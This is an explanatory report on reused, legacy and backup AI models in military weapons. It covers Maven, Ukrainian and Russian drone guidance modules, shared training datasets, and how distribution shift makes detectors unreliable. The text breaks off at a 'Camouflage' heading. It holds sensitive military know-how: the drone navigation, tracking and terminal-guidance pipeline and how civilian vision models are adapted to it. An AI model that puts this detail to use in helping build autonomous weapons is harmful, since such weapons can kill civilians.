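# Reused and Legacy AI Models in Military Weapons and Guidance Systems: Security and Control Risks

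## What are reused, legacy and backup AI models in a weapon?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence for limited tasks in and around weapons, such as finding a drone's position from its camera images or marking vehicles in a video feed. Many of the models that do these tasks were first built for other uses, such as processing images from civilian cameras. A reused model is a model, or part of one, used in a system or setting its makers did not design it for. A legacy model is one still in service after a newer version exists, or after conditions have changed from those it was tested in. A backup model is kept ready to take over if the main model, its data link or its computer fails.

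### Training and use

A model is a program whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules written by hand. To build one that tells trucks from buses, developers collect thousands of pictures in which people have marked the trucks, run them through the program, measure how far its answers are from the marks, and adjust a long list of numbers, called weights, to reduce the error. The model can be written as a function f(x; w), where x is the input, such as an image, and w is the weights. Training searches for a w that keeps the average error over the training examples small.

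After training, the developers freeze w and copy it to the computer that will run the model. From then on, the program only calculates f(x; w) for each new x. It usually learns nothing from new camera images until someone gathers new data, trains the model again and installs the result. A stored model can therefore get worse at its job even though w stays the same, because the inputs change. Engineers call a difference between the training data and the data in use a distribution shift.

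Training a model from scratch takes a great deal of data and computing, so most developers start from a pretrained model, whose weights were learned from general data. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples for their own task.

A narrow model does one job. A vehicle detector, for example, takes in an image and outputs boxes, each with a class such as "truck" and a confidence score. It can assign only the classes its makers gave it, so if they left out ambulances, it labels an ambulance as a truck or misses it. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* explains that such models suit drones because predictable, specific tasks, such as navigating without GPS, homing and locking on to a target, need little processing power or memory.

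A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, learns from web text, books and computer code. It can summarise a report, answer questions about it or write a program, but it normally needs far bigger computers than a small drone can carry. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that models tailored to one military purpose do better at that task than general ones, and that deep neural networks, the technique behind both, cannot solve tasks outside their training data. The second claim is too strong for the large general models of 2026, but it remains a sensible working assumption for a small vision model.

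### From sensor to weapon

A weapon system can go through six stages to strike a target: navigation, detection, classification, tracking, steering and release. The order varies, and some weapons skip a stage. For example, an aircraft releases a missile before the missile's final steering begins, while a one-way attack drone has no release stage because the drone itself explodes on arrival.

At any stage, a model's output can go to a person who then decides what to do, or straight to a motor, a fin or a fuse. The same detector, with the same weights, can be used either way, depending on how it is connected. Reuse deserves attention partly because a model that its makers tested with a person reviewing its output can end up in a system where nobody reviews it.

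How much a model may do without a person depends on policy as well as engineering. The most detailed public rules are in the US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which the White House ordered the Pentagon to review in 2026. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one meant to engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The software may still do a great deal within that limit, as the table shows.

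| Stage | What the software does | Its role when an operator selects the target |
|---|---|---|
| Navigate | Works out the position and holds the course | Acts |
| Detect | Finds objects in the sensor data | Advises, by pointing them out to the operator |
| Classify | Assigns each object to a class, such as "tank" | Advises |
| Track | Follows one object from frame to frame | Acts |
| Steer | Brings the weapon onto the target; over the last stretch, terminal guidance | Acts, on the operator's target |
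| Release | Fires, drops or detonates the munition | May choose the moment, but not the target |

A person selects the target after the classifying step and before the steering step. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The United States does not forbid such weapons, but most need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. Some supervised systems are exempt, such as those that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or massed attack.

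Under the Pentagon's directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a type of tank does not. A classifier outputs types, so a weapon sent to strike whatever its model labels "tank" is autonomous by the Pentagon's definition, however many people took part in the launch. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a harder case, in which a commander approves an attack on one tank formation that has scattered by the time the drones arrive. The directive leaves unclear whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to it.

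Software that only advises an operator still affects the operator's decisions. The operator chooses among the objects the software shows on the screen, and may never consider an object that the detector missed.

### In the loop and on the loop

With a human "in the loop", the weapon cannot engage a target until a person has chosen or approved it. With a human "on the loop", the weapon can carry out the whole engagement sequence alone while a person watches and can stop it. Just Security matches the first term roughly to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons and the second to what the directive calls operator-supervised autonomous weapons.

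The same hardware can be used with a person in the loop or on the loop. The US company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, and the drone can reportedly carry out an entire mission by itself. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator still made the final decision on each target, which puts the person in the loop. Design choices and operating procedures imposed this limit, and the procedures can change without any change to the model.

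If the radio link fails after a person in the loop has picked the target, the weapon can still carry out that choice. A person supervising from on the loop, however, can't stop the weapon once the link fails, because it no longer receives messages.

NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, reports that the Pentagon revised its targeting principles in April 2026 without public disclosure. The revised principles describe an expected shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This response is compatible with the principles because it describes current practice.

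### Reused, legacy and backup models

"Reused" describes where a model came from. Ukrainian developers, for example, have retrained publicly available models on combat data, according to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*. Similarly, Khlaaf and colleagues describe commercial laboratories working with militaries to fine-tune general language models on military data. Their central concern is that personal data inside commercial models can feed military surveillance and targeting. They also warn that such models lack the traceability that military engineering normally requires, meaning a documented history of every part of a system. The buyer of a commercial model often cannot find out which data went into it or who labelled them.

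A model is a "legacy" model when conditions have changed since it was tested. Suppose an army tests a vehicle detector on pictures of an enemy's trucks taken in summer. By winter there is snow, and the enemy has hung netting over the trucks. The detector is now a legacy model, even if its code is unchanged and no newer version exists. It may still work well, but only new tests can show whether it does.

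"Backup" describes a model's role, which is to replace the main model when it is unavailable. A drone might send its video to a large model on a ground computer and carry a smaller one on board that takes over tracking when jamming cuts the link. The smaller model is idle most of the time, but the drone depends on it entirely for tracking once the link is lost.

A single model can be reused, legacy and backup at once, because the terms describe its origin, age and role respectively. In a hypothetical drone, the onboard detector started as an open-source vision model for street scenes, which the manufacturer fine-tuned on pictures of military vehicles. Two years later, the ground computer gets a better model that is too large for the drone's chip, so the old detector stays on board for use when the link fails. An inventory that records only the main model on the ground would leave out the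 old detector.

### Why old models stay in service

Weapons end up with legacy AI models because weapons stay in service much longer than developers support the models. Boeing delivered its last B-52 bomber in 1962, and the US Air Force plans to fly the type into the 2050s. Commercial AI developers release new models every few months and eventually stop supporting the old ones. Anyone who builds a commercial model into a weapon has to either replace it many times over the weapon's life or keep using it after its developer stops supporting it.

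Keeping an old model is often easier than replacing it. The Department of Defense's directive requires further testing when a weapon is changed after its first operational tests, to make sure that critical safety features have not degraded. The rule is sound, but it adds work to every update. Keeping the old model can also be reasonable because its operators know its failings, whereas a new version may do better on average but fail in places where the old one did not.

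Cheap drones seem to escape the problem, since many last for a single flight. The model can outlive the airframe, however, when the factory copies the same file into the next batch. Reuse is also most attractive for these expendable machines, because free software keeps down the cost of each one, as CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found in interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers. (CSIS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, is a research institute in Washington.)

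### Maven and the model on board

The Maven Smart System, which the US military uses to find and strike targets, is a prominent decision-support system, meaning software that sorts information and suggests targets or actions to people who then decide. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017, and Palantir, a data company, is its main builder. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the system combines drone video, satellite images, radar and other intelligence on one map, and the version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Narrow vision models search the imagery and draw a yellow box around each possible target, and analysts check the labels. A user can then select a target, compare the aircraft or other weapons within reach by time, distance and fuel, and order the strike from the same screen. An algorithm ranks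 the options. Language models help analysts question the data and look for patterns across many detections. Anthropic's Claude filled that role until the government moved to withdraw it in 2026. *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters story published by Newsmax, reports Palantir's position that the software makes no lethal decisions and that humans select and approve the targets. It also reports that in March 2026 the Pentagon ordered Maven to be made a "program of record", which gives it stable long-term funding. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. A senior official credited it with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran, or roughly 340 a day.

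A model on board a drone, by contrast, runs on a small chip and handles a few of the six stages, often tracking and steering. According to Just Security, earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American drone that carries its own warhead, had terminal guidance that could pursue a selected target after the data link dropped. Once the link is lost, analysts can't recheck the label. Ukrainian firms also build guidance functions into add-on modules for many kinds of drone.

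Evidence about Maven is weak evidence about drone guidance, and vice versa, because the models are updated and checked differently. Technicians can replace a model on Maven's servers for many users at once, while a drone in a crate keeps its weights until somebody connects it to a computer. A human reviewer should see a wrong label in Maven before anyone fires, but nobody reviews a tracking error in the last seconds of a drone's flight. A high hit rate for drones, for example, would not show that Maven's target lists are sound.

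Militaries and manufacturers appear to have published very little about legacy models inside fielded weapons. Outsiders generally cannot learn which version of a model a given missile carries or when it was last tested. Even basic facts about how a weapon was used can be disputed. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones engaging retreating forces in Libya without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous, which the manufacturer denies. Much of the evidence on ageing, hidden faults and removal therefore comes from related systems: decision-support software, Ukrainian drones, and civilian models that researchers can inspect and test.

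## How is a guidance component built, and which parts are reused?

Ukraine has the fullest public record of how firms build guidance software for drones, because its officials and manufacturers talk about the work and foreign researchers have interviewed many of them. In August 2026 the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* counted more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision that Ukrainian forces use to strike targets, and 46 AI products on Brave1 Market, the government's marketplace for military technology. The marketplace offers optical stabilisation as well as target recognition and terminal guidance, so neither number shows how many weapons can distinguish a military vehicle from a civilian one.

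Much of this software goes into first-person-view (FPV) drones, small craft that a pilot flies by watching live video from the drone's camera.

### From position to impact

When jamming makes satellite navigation useless, a drone flying to a vehicle well behind the front can use its camera to find its position. Before launch, its crew loads satellite pictures of the area. In flight, the visual navigation software compares roads, rivers and the shape of the land in the camera image with those pictures, and takes the best match as the drone's position. Between matches, it can estimate movement from how the ground shifts between frames, a method called visual odometry. Small errors in these estimates add up until the next match corrects them. The software passes the position to the autopilot, which holds the course.

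Near the target, recognition software starts searching the camera images and passes its labelled boxes either to an operator or directly to the tracking software. The tracker finds the same object in each new frame and sends its position in the image to the terminal guidance software. That software calculates how far the drone is off course and sends corrections to the flight controller, the small computer that drives the motors. This loop repeats with every frame, so at 30 frames a second, a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour completes it about 540 times in its last 500 metres.

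The Ukrainian ministry describes the same sequence in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (June 2026). An operator flies the drone to a chosen map square, and the onboard software then takes over navigation and targeting. Fire Point, a Ukrainian maker of long-range drones and missiles, uses map matching more narrowly. Its chief executive, Irina Terekh, says in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (September 2026) that the company compares camera images with a map to make a final correction, and that a person should still make the final decision.

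Each function acts on the result it receives, even if that result is wrong. If visual navigation puts the drone one village too far east, the recognition software searches the wrong fields and may find a similar truck there. A simple tracker does not recheck what kind of object it is following, and the guidance software steers toward whatever the tracker follows. The Institute for the Study of War describes combat video from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locks on to an armoured vehicle, then swerves at the last moment into a pile of debris. The steering may have worked well, since a tracker that slipped from the vehicle to the debris would produce the same crash.

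### Following a mark or recognising an object

Tracking and recognition look alike on a screen because both can draw a box around a vehicle. In simple tracking, the pilot marks something in the picture and the software searches each new frame for the patch that most resembles it. The software needs no list of classes and tracks a tank, a hay bale or an ambulance the same way, because the pilot has already identified the object. Recognition software assigns the class itself, so an error in the model can cause the wrong object to be targeted.

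Analysts who looked at "AI drones" in 2025 found that the AI mostly did tracking. The Institute for the Study of War concluded in June that drones with machine vision could not distinguish targets independently. That autumn, the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* compared the usual "last-mile targeting" to the focus tracking that good cameras have had for years. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told the newspaper she suspected that marketing drove much of the talk about AI. UNIAN's *Україна різко поліпшила ефективність ударів своїх FPV-дронів*, a summary of a November 2025 report in Le Monde, quotes an operator in Ukraine's military intelligence who had tried dozens of drones with supposedly autonomous guidance and found none of them effective.

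Russia's Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, can track a target without classifying it. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (April 2026), the operator locks on to a target, and the software then follows a moving object that stands out from its background, even if jamming cuts the link. All the mass-produced versions have basic AI functions. Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 drones of one version in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 of the far more expensive Lancets.

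The TFL-1, made by the Kyiv company The Fourth Law, was the module that finally impressed the Ukrainian operator. It combines tracking with some recognition. A simple tracker follows a group of pixels, which changes as the drone gets closer or the vehicle drives through shadow. The company's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told the Kyiv Independent (*Ukrainian startup says its drones could work on their own*, July 2025) that his software instead identifies the vehicle's outline and flies at its middle. Velhan, in *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*, lists three modes: manual tracking, AI targeting, and an enhanced neural-network mode for armoured targets. The amount of recognition used in a strike can therefore depend on which mode the pilot has chosen.

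Recognition has spread since then. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (June 2026) describes automatic target recognition as already routine in Ukraine. In September 2026, the defence ministry and Brave1 held their first large test of guidance modules under common rules, described in the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, find and lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Drones from six of the seven manufacturers hit the vehicle at least twice in three attempts, and the ministry recommended those products for purchase. A module that hits only half the time has a 50% chance of passing this test, so a pass is weak evidence about any one product. The ministry also said that successful AI-guided strikes had increased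 tenfold since the start of the year, but gave no totals.

The 500-metre range matters because distant objects appear tiny in the image. In a 720-pixel-wide image covering 90 degrees, a six-metre truck at 500 metres is about four pixels wide. In May 2025, a Ukrainian manufacturer was still complaining that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at that range, according to the Institute for the Study of War. The 2026 test used larger multirotor drones, which can carry better cameras.

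Sources disagree about how autonomous Russia's V2U attack drone is. Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, reports that Ukrainian military intelligence describes it as able to search for and select targets by itself. CSIS's April study reports that early examples carried mobile-network modems, but those recovered in October and November 2025 had no communication link. It concludes that Russia has probably fielded a fully autonomous weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, published in June, holds that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, though Russia has come closest with the V2U. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because *Defining Autonomy* also expects an autonomous drone to plan its own route and choose how to strike.

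The April study also describes the V2U's software as working from contrast, shape and motion rather than classification. This is hard to reconcile with its report that the drone runs YOLOv5, which is designed to assign classes. Either way, the drone's choice of targets is a serious concern. In one reported attack in May 2025, seven V2Us left their planned mission after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then struck. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* judges that a well-trained model can recognise armoured vehicles and howitzers because they look distinctive. But soldiers on both sides also travel in civilian vehicles, which would be hard for a drone to distinguish from any other car.

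### A civilian model as the starting point

A firm that wants its own vehicle detector often starts from YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a family of free programs that find all the objects in an image in a single pass. The Kyiv Independent reports that much of Ukraine's visual AI relies on such open-source software, including YOLOv8. The V2U, one of Russia's most advanced drones, reportedly runs YOLOv5, which came out in 2020, five years before Ukraine recovered the drone.

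The firm can reuse both the program and its weights. YOLO's standard weights were trained on a public collection of everyday photographs in which people have marked 80 kinds of object, including "person", "car" and "truck" but not "tank". Developers who build on these weights assume that what the model learned from these photographs will help it detect vehicles seen from the air. They also assume that the downloaded file contains no hidden fault, which is hard to check.

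Companies also reuse their own civilian work. CSIS's study of Ukraine traces the target recognition of the American drone maker Skydio to a 2014 object tracker that let consumer drones follow athletes. Engineers later adapted it for military use. Skydio's visual navigation needed more rework because at first it worked only below 30 metres. Higher up, the cameras picked out too few features on the ground. The company eventually raised the limit to 300 metres with better methods and a large amount of its own data. A buyer who had installed the early version on a high-flying reconnaissance drone would have inherited the 30-metre limit.

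Sometimes it is mainly people and their experience that carry over from civilian products to weapons. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) recounts that before the war, Azhnyuk ran Petcube, which sold cameras that let owners watch their pets and throw them treats. He applied his experience with cheap cameras and image recognition to drones, but NPR's account gives no indication that he reused Petcube's software.

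### Military images

To fine-tune the detector, the firm needs labelled pictures of military vehicles, and in 2022 Ukraine had few. A volunteer team that later became the defence ministry's Avengers group collected video from fixed cameras along main roads and trained models to spot passing Russian equipment. When Russian forces withdrew from the north, this traffic stopped in most areas, and the models lost much of their use within months. According to CSIS, the team had to turn to drone footage, in which object size, viewing angle and picture quality all vary. It wrote common labelling rules, built a large general dataset, and kept a separate test set with vehicles under camouflage, in bushes and behind anti-drone nets.

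Other firms now reuse that work. A drone manufacturer can ask for footage that matches its camera and flying height, and train its model inside the ministry's protected system. In August 2026 the ministry gave Ukrainian defence companies access to Avengers Labs, a platform with five million labelled battlefield frames. More than 100 companies were already using another service, Brave1 Dataroom, which focuses on aerial targets. UNN's *Ukraine and NATO have developed AI models for predicting UAV attacks* (October 2026) reports that the United Kingdom has become the first foreign partner on Avengers Labs, so British firms can train on the same frames.

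Every user of a shared dataset assumes that its labels are correct and its images resemble what the drone will encounter. Volunteers and private companies did part of the labelling for Avengers. If they mistook one vehicle for another, many firms' models may have learned the same mistake. Camera quality also limits what the models can distinguish. Bondar pointed out in 2025 that most of Ukraine's footage comes from cheap analogue cameras. She said models could tell a tank from a person, but nobody had worked out how to tell a soldier from a civilian.

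Some developers, such as the Ukrainian company ZIR, train their detectors on open-source data instead. CSIS lists civilian cars and minivans, along with tanks and artillery, among the target types ZIR's detector can identify. Simulators are another possible source of training data because they can render a tank in any weather and label it automatically. Developers who train on simulated scenes assume that the scenes look enough like real video. Ukrainian officials and firms mostly describe training on real footage, and the combat simulator that CSIS describes at Russian drone schools trains pilots rather than models.

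Performance figures need a date and a setting. The ministry stated in August 2026 that its Avengers software detects 70% of enemy equipment in video streams and takes 2.2 seconds per item. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?* traces both figures to a ministry report from 2025. The figures are for software that analyses video for the army's shared battlefield system, so they don't show how accurate a detector on a drone is. They also leave out false alarms, which matter because a system can find more real tanks by marking more things as tanks.

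### Fitting the model to a weapon

The fine-tuned detector often runs too slowly on the computer a small drone can carry. Developers therefore choose a small model or compress a larger one, for example by storing each weight with fewer digits. The Fourth Law told CSIS that it had optimised its object recognition to run on very cheap hardware. Developers who compress a model assume that the smaller version behaves like the one they tested, but it may recognise particular objects less reliably even if its average accuracy barely changes.

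The computer is usually a commercial product as well. CSIS examined records of 705 sensors, processors and memory units, all capable of supporting AI, that Ukraine had recovered from Russian drones. American companies accounted for nearly 57% of the processors, and Chinese companies for less than 9% of all the parts. These parts show that Russia can build AI-guided weapons without military-grade electronics, although CSIS notes that a capable chip does not prove that a drone used AI. Builders who use commercial chips assume that parts made for factories, cameras or hobby projects will withstand vibration, cold and heat, and will remain available to buy.

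Installers connect the model to the drone's camera and flight controller. In Ukraine, the model often comes in an add-on module smaller than a bar of soap. *Ukrainian developer of AI systems for FPV drones attracts funding* (Hubina, 2025) reported in July 2025 that more than a dozen major manufacturers had integrated one such module, the TFL-1. In July 2026, 24 Канал's *Український FPV-дрон з ШІ навчився атакувати навіть після втрати зв'язку* reported that another drone with the module, made by TAF Industries, had received official approval.

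The TFL-1 is cheap. The Kyiv Independent reported in July 2025 that it added roughly $70 to the cost of a drone, and Le Monde reported $50 to $100 that November. According to Velhan's summary of the Le Monde report, the module steers the drone over the last 400 to 500 metres, and NPR still gave 500 metres in October 2026. The developers say the TAF drone's pilot can lock on to a target from up to a kilometre away.

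A module moved to another weapon also depends on assumptions about the camera's position, the drone's speed and the way it turns. ZIR takes several weeks to a month to fit its kit to a new drone, because every design requires manual adjustment. Azhnyuk has called his software "more or less agnostic" and easy to transfer from FPV drones to fixed-wing aircraft and even missiles. UNN's experts were more cautious about missiles, which work on similar principles but fly much faster and so place far higher demands on guidance. At 800 kilometres an hour, a weapon covers the last 500 metres in a little over two seconds, compared with 18 seconds for a drone at 100 kilometres an hour.

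Reports of how well the installed module works differ widely. Azhnyuk cited preliminary results from one brigade, whose hit rate rose from 20% to 80%. The military intelligence operator said that all ten of his launches hit. A pilot in the Nemesis brigade counted ten successes in 20 launches and could not tell what happened to the other ten, according to UNIAN. His unit already succeeded in about half of its ordinary FPV missions, so those numbers alone do not show an improvement. However, pilots may have saved the module for targets that an ordinary drone could not reach, such as vehicles behind a hill that blocks the radio signal. The makers of the TAF drone claim two to four times as many successful missions, but 24 Канал notes that they have not explained how they tested this. The module probably helps where pilots would otherwise lose control, but no published figure reliably shows how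 much.

### Updates in the field

Once the detector is in service, the enemy starts changing how targets look. Euromaidan Press reported in June 2026 that Russian crews had painted vehicles with zebra-like stripes to confuse recognition software. Developers respond by collecting new footage, retraining the model and distributing the new weights. The team behind Zvook, a Ukrainian microphone network that identifies aircraft by sound, needs about a week to gather enough recordings of a new drone. It then updates every listening station remotely, which it could not do with drones packed in crates.

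The Russian company Kronshtadt offers a retraining system called Mushtra-E, which lets an air base or field unit collect images from its own drones, retrain the recognition model and reload it without sending sensitive pictures to anyone else. Customers assume that their recent footage is good enough to train on and that somebody will maintain the system. According to CSIS, industry observers were describing Kronshtadt as heading for bankruptcy by August 2025.

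An update can also carry old parts into a new weapon. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* describes how Russia changes its Geran long-range attack drones within weeks in response to Ukrainian defences. The Geran-4 and Geran-5, which appeared in 2026, share many subsystems with earlier types, including one that Russia has reportedly stopped producing. Engineers had earlier put a jet engine into the old airframe, which was too weak for the higher speed, and they had to redesign it. Reused software can fail in a similar way when a faster drone gives it less time to work, but the weakness is not visible.

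### Why developers reuse parts

The most obvious reason to reuse models is cost. A guidance module would not stay near $70 if every manufacturer had to train a model from scratch. In July 2025 the company estimated that the TFL-1 added 10–20% to the price of a drone, and four months later Le Monde put the figure at less than 10%. Speed matters as much in a war where countermeasures appear within weeks. CSIS found that existing computer-vision software lets Ukrainian engineers build prototypes and update them quickly.

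Labelled military data is also scarce, while a company with civilian customers can collect images every day. CSIS found that Russia's most successful AI work takes place in firms that serve both civilian and military customers, because they have larger and more varied datasets and can test their software in daily use. Russian developers build government and military software on foreign language models, such as Llama from the United States and Qwen from China, rather than training large models of their own.

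Reuse can limit quality. The Kyiv Independent said that free software such as YOLOv8 is unlikely to be the best in the world. In May 2025, an expert quoted by the Institute for the Study of War warned that Ukraine's AI, which came from commercial and open sources, was reaching its limits and needed more investment. The 2026 test results suggest that Ukrainian firms have since overcome some of those limits, at least for armoured vehicles in the open.

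### Why civilian and military versions look alike

ZALA Aero, which makes the Lancet, also sells drones that inspect energy sites and look for fires and floods. A Lancet operator said in an interview that he could switch on an AI feature called "Ira", which takes over in the final approach. CSIS found the name, spelled IRRA, in descriptions of ZALA's civilian drones and inferred that both lines use the same software architecture. A shared name is weak evidence of shared code, and Ukrainian specialists who studied video of one Lancet strike thought that a person had steered it to the end. But ZALA publishes almost nothing about its military AI, so outsiders had little other evidence.

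Better access to a component would not always show whether it is civilian or military. A civilian traffic detector and a military one can share the same program and most of the same training, and differ only in their final weights and list of classes. Even the list may not distinguish them, because "truck" is a useful class for both a road authority and an artillery unit. A simple tracker like the Molniya's has no classes. It is part of a weapon only because it is connected to a warhead, and the same software could follow a cyclist for a sports broadcast.

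Ukrainian firms also encrypt their onboard software so that Russia can't copy it from captured drones. But the encryption hides a module's origins from anyone without the key, including a friendly army that wants to know which old model is inside.

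## Why does a model that once worked become unreliable?

A stored model's weights do not decay. It becomes unreliable because the images it receives change, or because the right answers do.

Training makes a model's average error small over one distribution, p(x, y), which describes how often each input x occurs with each true class y in the training data. In use, the data follow another distribution, q(x, y). Training does not limit the model's average error over q, which may be small or large. Developers need labelled examples from q to measure that error directly, and after a sudden change they do not yet have any.

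### Three kinds of shift

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) defines the kinds of shift using the factors of p(x, y), the joint distribution of inputs x and classes y. This distribution equals p(x) × p(y | x), which is how often an input occurs times the chance that something with that appearance belongs to class y. It also equals p(y) × p(x | y), which is how common a class is times the chance that a member of it looks like x.

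In a covariate shift, the inputs p(x) change but the right label for any given input does not. Snow or a new camera can cause one. The paper's examples include blurred images, a worn sensor mounting that vibrates more, and a module that expects Celsius in a system that uses Fahrenheit. A person would still correctly label a tank in snow, but a model may miss it because during training it only needed to pick out a dark shape on pale sand.

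In a label shift, the relative frequency of the classes, p(y), changes, but the members of each class look the same as before. For example, if the enemy withdraws some of its tanks from an area that a drone still patrols, the remaining tanks look the same but are rarer relative to the cars and tractors there.

In a concept shift, the relationship between inputs and labels changes, so p(y | x) changes even if p(x) does not. Suppose an army starts moving troops in a common make of civilian van. The van looks the same as it did last month, but the label "civilian" is no longer reliable. The opposite change is more dangerous for civilians. If an army sells old trucks to farmers, the model will keep labelling those trucks as military. Software that only checks whether incoming images look unusual will not detect either change.

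### Fewer targets, more false alarms

Label shift is easy to overlook because the model makes each kind of mistake at the same rate as before. For example, a detector might find 90% of targets and wrongly flag 1% of other objects in two areas, examining 100,000 objects in each.

| | 1 object in 10 is a target | 1 object in 1,000 is a target |
|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 10,000 | 100 |
| Targets found (90%) | 9,000 | 90 |
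| Other objects flagged (1%) | 900 | 999 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 9,000 of 9,900, or 91% | 90 of 1,089, or 8% |

If a share t of all objects are targets, and the detector flags a share s of the targets and a share f of everything else, then the share of alarms that are right is ts / (ts + (1 − t)f). To bring that share back to 91% in the second area while still finding 90% of the targets, developers would have to cut false alarms from one in every 100 non-targets to about one in 11,000. They could instead raise the confidence a detection needs before it appears on the screen, but the detector would then miss more targets.

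Maven, the American targeting system, still made ten wrong detections per square kilometre long after it arrived in Ukraine, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of a book on Maven by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. At that rate, it would make 1,000 wrong detections over 100 square kilometres. If that area held 50 enemy vehicles and Maven found them all, fewer than 5% of its detections would be right.

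Tests can also mislead when targets are more common in the test pictures than in the field. If half of a developer's test pictures show a tank, the developer will see far fewer false alarms per real tank than a crew flying over farmland, where tanks are rare.

### Why confidence stays high

When a model becomes unreliable, its confidence scores often do not fall, so users lose a useful warning. In a common design, a classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. With two classes, the confidence in the higher-scoring one is 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d is the gap between the scores, so a gap of 2.2 gives 90%. The formula does not account for how closely the image resembles the training data, so an unfamiliar object that scores 2.2 higher as a missile launcher than as a truck is also labeled a missile launcher with 90% confidence.

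Developers can adjust a model's confidence percentages against test data until about 90% of the detections marked "90%" are right. The adjustment holds for data similar to the test data but can fail when the data changes.

In 2021 Daniel Simpson, a US Air Force general, described an extreme case, which Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental program had performed well with a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When it received data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25% of the time, but its confidence was 90%. Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. Defense One did not report how many images the test used, so the 25% is only a rough figure. But an operator who had hidden every detection below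 80% confidence would probably still have seen most of the wrong ones.

When field data is unlabelled, a model's accuracy can be estimated by averaging its confidence. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) shows mathematically that such estimates tend to be too high under distribution shift, and that the size of the error depends closely on how far the mix of labels the detector assigns has moved. The paper proposes comparing the detector's outputs with the mix of true labels in the training data, and treating a growing distance between them as a sign of lost accuracy. This should work best where the true mix in the field is still about the same as in training. If targets have become rarer, the distance could grow even though the detector is making no new kinds of mistake.

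### Maven in new places

Maven has the fullest public record of how military models perform in new conditions. Its first object-recognition algorithm went into use in December 2017. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that a week into combat trials, it identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), another review of Manson's book, reports that special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it, and that even after they had found some uses for it, more than half of its detections were wrong. Both figures could be true, since the 80% figure may not count false alarms.

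The models improved in Afghanistan but then failed elsewhere. According to The Economist, their success rate dropped from 70% there to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine in 2022, the models could not recognise tanks, distinguish intact tanks from those without turrets, or pick out objects in snow. Manson told The Wire China that detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The Americans then gathered satellite images of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv and had their contractors retrain the models, after which the scores began to recover.

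The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts, and fewer than 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), an article about a strike apparently based on outdated target records, repeats these figures. They are now dated, because developers have had at least two years to retrain the models. They also don't measure speed. In one test on the same video, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd, and Maven took less than one second.

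No newer overall figure appears to be public, and Kraus notes that the project has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years. Manson's reporting suggests that recognition at sea is still weak. The US military began a large effort in 2023 to collect images of Chinese ships, and its software has recognised a Chinese destroyer in a demonstration for the top US general. But Manson says accuracy is still lower than anyone would want. Some of the boats that carry the software have only one camera, and a single drop of spray on the lens can disrupt tracking.

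The US military also tried to reuse Maven's models on board drones, after first building them to find things like tanks in satellite images. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that automatic target recognition has not succeeded on these American drones, partly because developers delivered algorithms late and struggled to fit them to many different aircraft. The change of viewpoint from satellite to drone was therefore only one of several obstacles.

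### Camouflage

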